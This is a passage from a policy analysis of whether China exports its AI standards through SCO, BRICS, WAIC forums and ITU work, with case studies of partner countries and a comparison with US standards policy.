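SCO leaders added political support that September with a declaration that commits them to strengthening coordination of AI technical standards, among other things. The text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* names nine countries and omits India. The mechanism's basic documents were still in draft by late January 2026, according to the SCO (2026). The heads of the standards agencies adopted a joint action plan in Moscow on 14 May. The SCO's notice (2026) lists AI as one of several "promising areas" and does not mention an AI working group.

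Eight days later, officials and experts from China, Russia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan held a smaller meeting in Xi'an that covered AI among other fields. They acknowledged that their countries do not recognise one another's tests and certificates, which suggests that much work remains. SESEC's *China-Russia-Kazakhstan-Kyrgyzstan Standardization Exchange Held in China* (2026) reports that they agreed to compare standards regularly, develop joint laboratories and pursue mutual recognition through key projects. Kazakhstan had signed its memorandum with SAC less than three years earlier.

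**BRICS**, a group of 11 emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has its own standards memorandum. Its standards bodies were reviewing a draft in 2025, according to SESEC's *Brazil Takes Over Chairmanship of the BRICS Standardization Bodies Leaders’ Meeting* (2025). A majority signed it at a meeting in Bengaluru in July 2026, while the rest were waiting for national approval, according to Ease My Prep's *India Hosts BRICS National Standards Bodies Meeting in Bengaluru* (2026), an exam-preparation site's summary of the Indian government's release. The summary does not say whether China signed.

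The BRICS memorandum covers the usual exchange of information, technical collaboration and training. China is one of several countries with a say in this group. Outlook Business' *BRICS MoU on standardisation would create framework for collaboration* (2026) reported that AI was on the agenda in Bengaluru, where India planned to present its own work on AI standards.

China has also raised AI in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), where its partners include rich countries. Byung Goo Kang, vice-chair of APEC's standards committee, said in August 2026 that mutual recognition "looks very good" but faces many barriers in practice (China Daily, *APEC eyes need for standards to cover AI*, 2026).

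### The Shanghai AI standards forums

The World AI Conference in Shanghai has included a forum on AI standards in each of the past two years. At the forum in July 2025, Xiao Han of SAC called for faster release of key standards and closer international alignment, according to SESEC (2025). CESI and more than 70 companies also launched a joint initiative on shared protocols for AI agents. The initiative is the forum's most concrete result because it started the work that led to the GB/Z 185 series, but the series is a Chinese national document and its leading drafters are Chinese.

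SESEC's report on the July 2026 forum, *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026), describes an international version of QiuSuo, a Chinese set of tests for computing power, language models, agents and robots. QiuSuo's publishers, which include CESI, Huawei and Baidu, want countries to recognise one another's test results. If a ministry in Ghana accepted QiuSuo scores when it bought a chatbot, Chinese test methods would shape its choice even if Ghanaian law contained no Chinese standard. SESEC does not report that any foreign government accepts QiuSuo scores.

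CESI has also begun drafting global guidelines for industrial embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines in factories, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). Its partners on the guidelines include the British Standards Institution and the Russian Academy of Sciences.

One session was about helping emerging economies build capacity for AI standards. SESEC names speakers only from British, Russian and Chinese institutions, and it names no standards agency from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia among the forum's participants. The session's participants agreed only to explore ways to achieve mutual recognition of AI testing.

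## Is China exporting its AI standards?

The charge that China exports its AI standards can mean that China intends its partners to use them, that partners do use them, or that their use does harm. Each claim needs its own evidence. A policy document from Beijing can show what China wants, but not what a ministry in Nairobi has done. If the ministry has adopted a Chinese standard, the result could be a harmful dependence or simply a cheaper system.

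### What China intends

*AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes the most detailed recent case that China is exporting its AI standards. The Digital Silk Road is the technology branch of the Belt and Road Initiative. Thibaut's evidence of China's intentions comes mostly from Chinese domestic documents, which are blunter than the plans China writes for foreign readers. A December 2017 action plan on standards along the Belt and Road prioritised harmonising standards in several new fields, including AI. According to Thibaut, a 2021 national framework then set the goal of turning Chinese domestic standards into de facto international standards (ones that spread through use) in priority high-tech fields.

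China's ambition to export its technology standards dates back to at least 2021, when LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* quoted an official aim to "make our country’s technology standards international standards". Thibaut also finds this aim in the 2024 AI standards guidelines, but the evidence there is weaker because the guidelines set no target for adoption abroad.

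The Chinese government describes its aim as a public good. Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026 that states should build a "just and equitable system for global AI governance", as quoted in The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026), which is critical of China. China Daily's *Real-world solutions* (2026) presents Belt and Road cooperation as a source of affordable AI that partners can adapt.

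*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), by scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a fuller version of the argument. A few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, the leading models and the influence over standards. The paper argues that without help, developing countries could remain suppliers of data and adopters of other people's rules, and that open models, training and shared infrastructure would give them some capacity of their own.

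This is a serious answer to the accusation of bad motives, but it does not contradict Thibaut's documents, because a government can sincerely offer poorer countries cheap AI and also want that AI built to its own standards.

Some Western researchers doubt how much control Beijing has over international standard-setting. *Will China Set Global Tech Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, rejects the idea that China has learned to "dominate" standards bodies. It argues that government policy has mainly given Chinese organisations more means and more reason to take part. It treats the coordinated Chinese effort on 5G mobile networks as an exception that depended on a real technical lead. An earlier study by the Atlantic Council's GeoTech Center, based on interviews and membership data, also found no cause for concern at the time about unfair Chinese influence over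 standards bodies.

Thibaut accepts that firms and provinces carry out most Digital Silk Road projects, often for their own reasons, and that Tencent and Alibaba have relabelled existing investments in Southeast Asia to win political support.

The sceptics' evidence is mostly about international bodies, where other members can object to a Chinese draft. It is weaker evidence about loans or sales between China and a single partner. Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study for the American standards agency NIST, expected Chinese influence in international bodies to vary by committee, but expected China to make steady gains in de facto standards.

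Critics also disagree about what China wants now. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* argues that China wants governments to set AI standards under the ITU, with little say for companies or civil society. China's 2025 action plan only partly supports this claim, because it also names ISO and IEC and calls on industry to help write standards.

Basu (2026) argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that China is shifting from exporting infrastructure and the technical standards that go with it to reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance. If Basu is right, Beijing may now care more about how a partner votes at the UN than about whether that partner adopts a GB standard.

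The documents support the general claim that China wants its standards to spread, and China has named AI as one of the fields. They don't show China requiring any partner to adopt a particular AI standard.

### The facial recognition dispute at the ITU

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House accused Chinese companies of trying to "shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance", as The Diplomat (2025) reported. The best-known example became public in December 2019, when the Financial Times reported on leaked ITU documents. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) names the telecoms companies ZTE and China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua among the firms seeking approval. The proposed standards would let different companies' surveillance equipment work together.

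This kind of compatibility usually helps buyers, who can then mix suppliers, but the draft's content alarmed critics. *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), by ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, describes a requirement to store facial features, including race and skin colour, in a database. The suggested uses included police checks on people in public places and comparing a list of fugitives with the local population. Human rights lawyers objected that the text went beyond technical specification into policy. The entry for race was especially troubling because China had used facial recognition against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

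The ITU eventually dropped the disputed draft, according to its records. The draft's entry, ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), dates from November 2017, two years before the leak. In March 2020, the ITU moved the draft from its fast approval track to its traditional one, which gives governments a formal consultation. On 6 April 2021, 19 European states and the EU proposed dropping it, in a submission listed as ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021). Later that month, the study group agreed to stop work on the draft, which is now listed as "Discontinued".

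At the same meeting, the experts responsible for the abandoned draft completed three other surveillance standards, on software-defined cameras, edge computing for video surveillance and tests for surveillance networks, according to the ITU (2021) summary of results. They also began four new projects.

One of the group's existing projects was a standard for recognising vehicles in surveillance video. The project page for ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018) lists both editors of the abandoned facial recognition draft. ITU members gave initial consent to the text in October 2025, and it became ITU's *F.743.36* (2025). The standard covers data security as well as performance, and its suggested uses include public security.

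The United States is therefore right that Chinese companies tried to shape these standards, but the facial recognition draft had been abandoned four years before the White House made the charge.

ITIF notes that ITU standards are voluntary, so even a bad one would bind nobody, and that China has often failed to build support for its proposals there. But voluntary standards can still matter a good deal to governments that lack the staff to write their own, and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* reports that developing countries are more likely than others to adopt ITU standards as policy.

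### Do partners use Chinese AI standards?

The strongest argument that China is exporting its AI standards, or soon will, is that its companies sell technology in layers. Thibaut describes a "Chinese tech stack" in which a country buys a telecoms network, then cloud services that work well with it, then AI applications that run on that cloud. Each purchase makes the next Chinese product more convenient and switching suppliers more expensive. If the layers follow Chinese specifications, the country ends up using those specifications too.

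Thibaut's evidence for the last step is weaker. The report first describes China's 108 standardization agreements as deals that tie infrastructure loans to the use of Chinese standards, but later as ordinary cooperation agreements. The second description better matches what the standards agency has published. Thibaut also cites a count of 155 Chinese-financed projects between 2000 and 2017 that used or enabled AI. The projects were worth $4.5 billion and spanned 65 countries, but the count doesn't show which standards they followed.

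Exporting Chinese equipment does not necessarily mean exporting Chinese standards, as the history of mobile networks shows. By 2021, Huawei had built about half of Africa's 3G networks and 70% of its 4G networks, according to Thibaut. Yet China's own 3G standard, TD-SCDMA, was never widely adopted abroad, as LeidenAsiaCentre notes. Huawei won the market by building to standards that foreign operators already used.

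Four partners with different ties to China give a better idea of what is happening in AI. All four have signed the WAICO agreement. The clearest proof that they use Chinese standards would be a GB number in one of their AI laws, strategies or tenders. Neither Basu nor Thibaut's account of how the Digital Silk Road works cites such a case. Only the laws and tenders themselves could rule out such a case or show whether these countries rely on ISO and IEC standards, EU rules or nothing. The evidence below, on equipment, models and official ties, is less direct.

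**Malaysia** is the strongest example of use in practice. Yao reports that the Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and on open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Malaysia's national AI platform and an associated laboratory have adapted models from another Chinese developer, Z.ai.

The chips are more likely than the models to bring in Chinese specifications. Programmers often have to rewrite software to move it from one maker's AI chips to another's, so Skyvast's engineers probably work with the Chinese maker's programming interface every day, though that interface may be the company's own design rather than a national standard. The models are less binding because they are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them. The Malaysian laboratory has already modified Z.ai's.

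**Kazakhstan** has closer official ties. It has a memorandum with SAC, and its president attended the 2026 Shanghai conference, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026). The Ukrainian service presents the conference as an offer of an alternative to Western AI standards, but Kazakhstan does not seem to have taken up much of that offer. In May 2026, China and Kazakhstan still did not recognise each other's tests and certificates for ordinary goods, so they are unlikely to have done so for AI.

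**Pakistan** has formally adopted Chinese standards for household appliances, according to SAC, but for AI there is evidence only of a sales effort. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that the Chinese hosts of the 2026 conference pitched open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia and Zambia. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly support Urdu, which could make them attractive to a Pakistani ministry. A ministry that used one would depend on a Chinese model, though not necessarily on a Chinese standard.

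Thibaut lists Kenya among the Digital Silk Road's major African partners, along with Ethiopia, South Africa and Egypt. This partnership makes Kenya a likely customer for Chinese AI, but it does not show which standards Kenya would write into a contract.

Basu thought in May 2026 that developing countries were using Chinese AI products selectively but had not backed China's proposed institutions. The WAICO signings two months later made the point about institutions out of date, but these four countries still use Chinese AI products selectively. SESEC calls it an "open question" whether WAICO will lead to de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards.

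Chinese scholars give reasons to expect slow progress. Yao finds that most countries in the Global South lack a systematic AI strategy and that their regulators struggle to assess AI risks. Such regulators would have trouble applying any detailed standard, including a Chinese one.

*Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026) adds that BRICS members have different laws and depend on Western technology to different degrees. They must also consider EU rules, because multinational companies often apply those rules worldwide to keep access to the European market. In Jiang's account, the West already exports its rules, and China and its partners are trying to catch up.

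### Does the use of Chinese standards do harm?

The main economic worry is lock-in. A city that has built its traffic control, cameras and public services around one supplier's system may be unable to afford to switch if that supplier raises its prices. Thibaut warns that Chinese standards could deepen this dependence and shut out foreign competitors.

A standard can also reduce lock-in. If its text is public and any company may use it, a rival can build a compatible product and a city can change supplier. Lock-in is worse where the specification is secret or where only Chinese firms make products that meet it. The harm depends as much on the contract's terms as on the standard's origin.

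Low prices are a benefit to weigh against the risk. According to Thibaut, Chinese cloud services in Southeast Asia commonly cost 20% to 40% less than American ones, and Basu agrees that Chinese offers are often cheaper and quicker to deploy. The terms can still be disappointing. Tanzania's Chinese-financed broadband network extended coverage, but Thibaut reports that procurement followed Chinese regulations and that local firms got mostly low-value work.

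Some Chinese scholars take lock-in seriously too. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), also from Fudan, recommends that developing countries put "non-lock-in" clauses in their cooperation agreements. Such a clause might require the supplier to hand over data in a common format when the contract ends. The recommendation applies to all foreign suppliers, but it would be a useful test of China's public-good argument, because a supplier that accepted the clause would give up some of its hold over the customer.

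A second worry is political. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, argues that exported AI carries "ideological norms, values and biases". Basu gives the example of a Chinese language model that censors material on the right to protest wherever it runs. Research cited in Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* provides some evidence for this. Some companies outside China have tried, and sometimes failed, to remove pro-government bias from a DeepSeek model, while others did not try.

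The bias is harmful, but it comes from how the developer trained the model. A country could reject every Chinese standard and still import the bias by downloading the model. Adopting a Chinese standard for data formats would not prevent a country from running a French or American model.

Surveillance raises a similar problem. ITIF argues that governments impose their values on technology mainly through law, so human rights advocates should concentrate on legislation. This is persuasive for a country whose courts and data protection authority can restrain the police, but less so for one that acquires surveillance equipment before regulating it. Bulelani Jili, a scholar whom Thibaut quotes on African purchases of surveillance tools, sees the danger in the gap between adopting the tools and regulating them. Until regulation follows, a product's defaults, such as a database field for race, can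 serve as the rules.

These arguments show how a Chinese AI standard could cause harm, but not that one already has, because nobody has yet documented a partner that uses such a standard.

### How the United States promotes its own standards

Many of the aims that critics attribute to China also appear in American policy. In the introduction to its AI Action Plan, the White House argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards. It also wants to use American influence in standards bodies to promote approaches that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" (quoted in ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan*, 2025). Basu quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan telling delegates at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," which he said includes American chips.

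Governments used standards to favour their own industries long before AI. The Diplomat's *Should the West Fear China's Increasing Role in Technical Standard Setting* (2021) cites a 1980s European television standard that kept Japanese companies out. This precedent weakens the claim that China invented the practice, though such exclusion can still do harm.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
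| Public message to partners | AI as a public good; UN-centred governance | Use of the American AI stack |
| Who leads standards work at home | A state agency, with companies on its committees | Private bodies and companies |
| Main ways of reaching partners | Agreements between standards agencies, state-backed projects, open-weight models | Sales of chips, cloud services and models; influence in international bodies |
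| Government finance for infrastructure, 2013–2021 | $679 billion | $76 billion |
| An obstacle of its own | Distrust over data and surveillance | Export controls on its own technology |

The finance figures, which Thibaut cites from the US Government Accountability Office, cover five sectors, not just AI. They suggest that finance is the largest difference between the two countries. A Chinese company can arrive with a loan from a state bank, and the loan contract could include Chinese standards. According to ITIF, another difference is that Beijing can coordinate its companies and put pressure on foreign governments at the same time. It reports that when Huawei proposed a redesign of the internet's basic protocol at the ITU in 2019, China used technology projects to build support in Africa and persuaded Malaysia to lead the effort. The proposal failed after the United States and European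 countries organised against it.

The United States has advantages that do not depend on diplomacy. American companies own about 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure, by Thibaut's figures, so developers in the Global South often work to American specifications without any government asking them to. Cai and Guan add that the United States shapes AI governance in practice through its leading model developers, its safety assessment standards and its controls on chip exports. The Atlantic Council points out that the chip controls also limit what US companies can offer as a complete package. A ministry that cannot get enough American chips may buy Chinese ones, whatever it thinks of Chinese standards. The Council considers governance the weakest part of the American offer.
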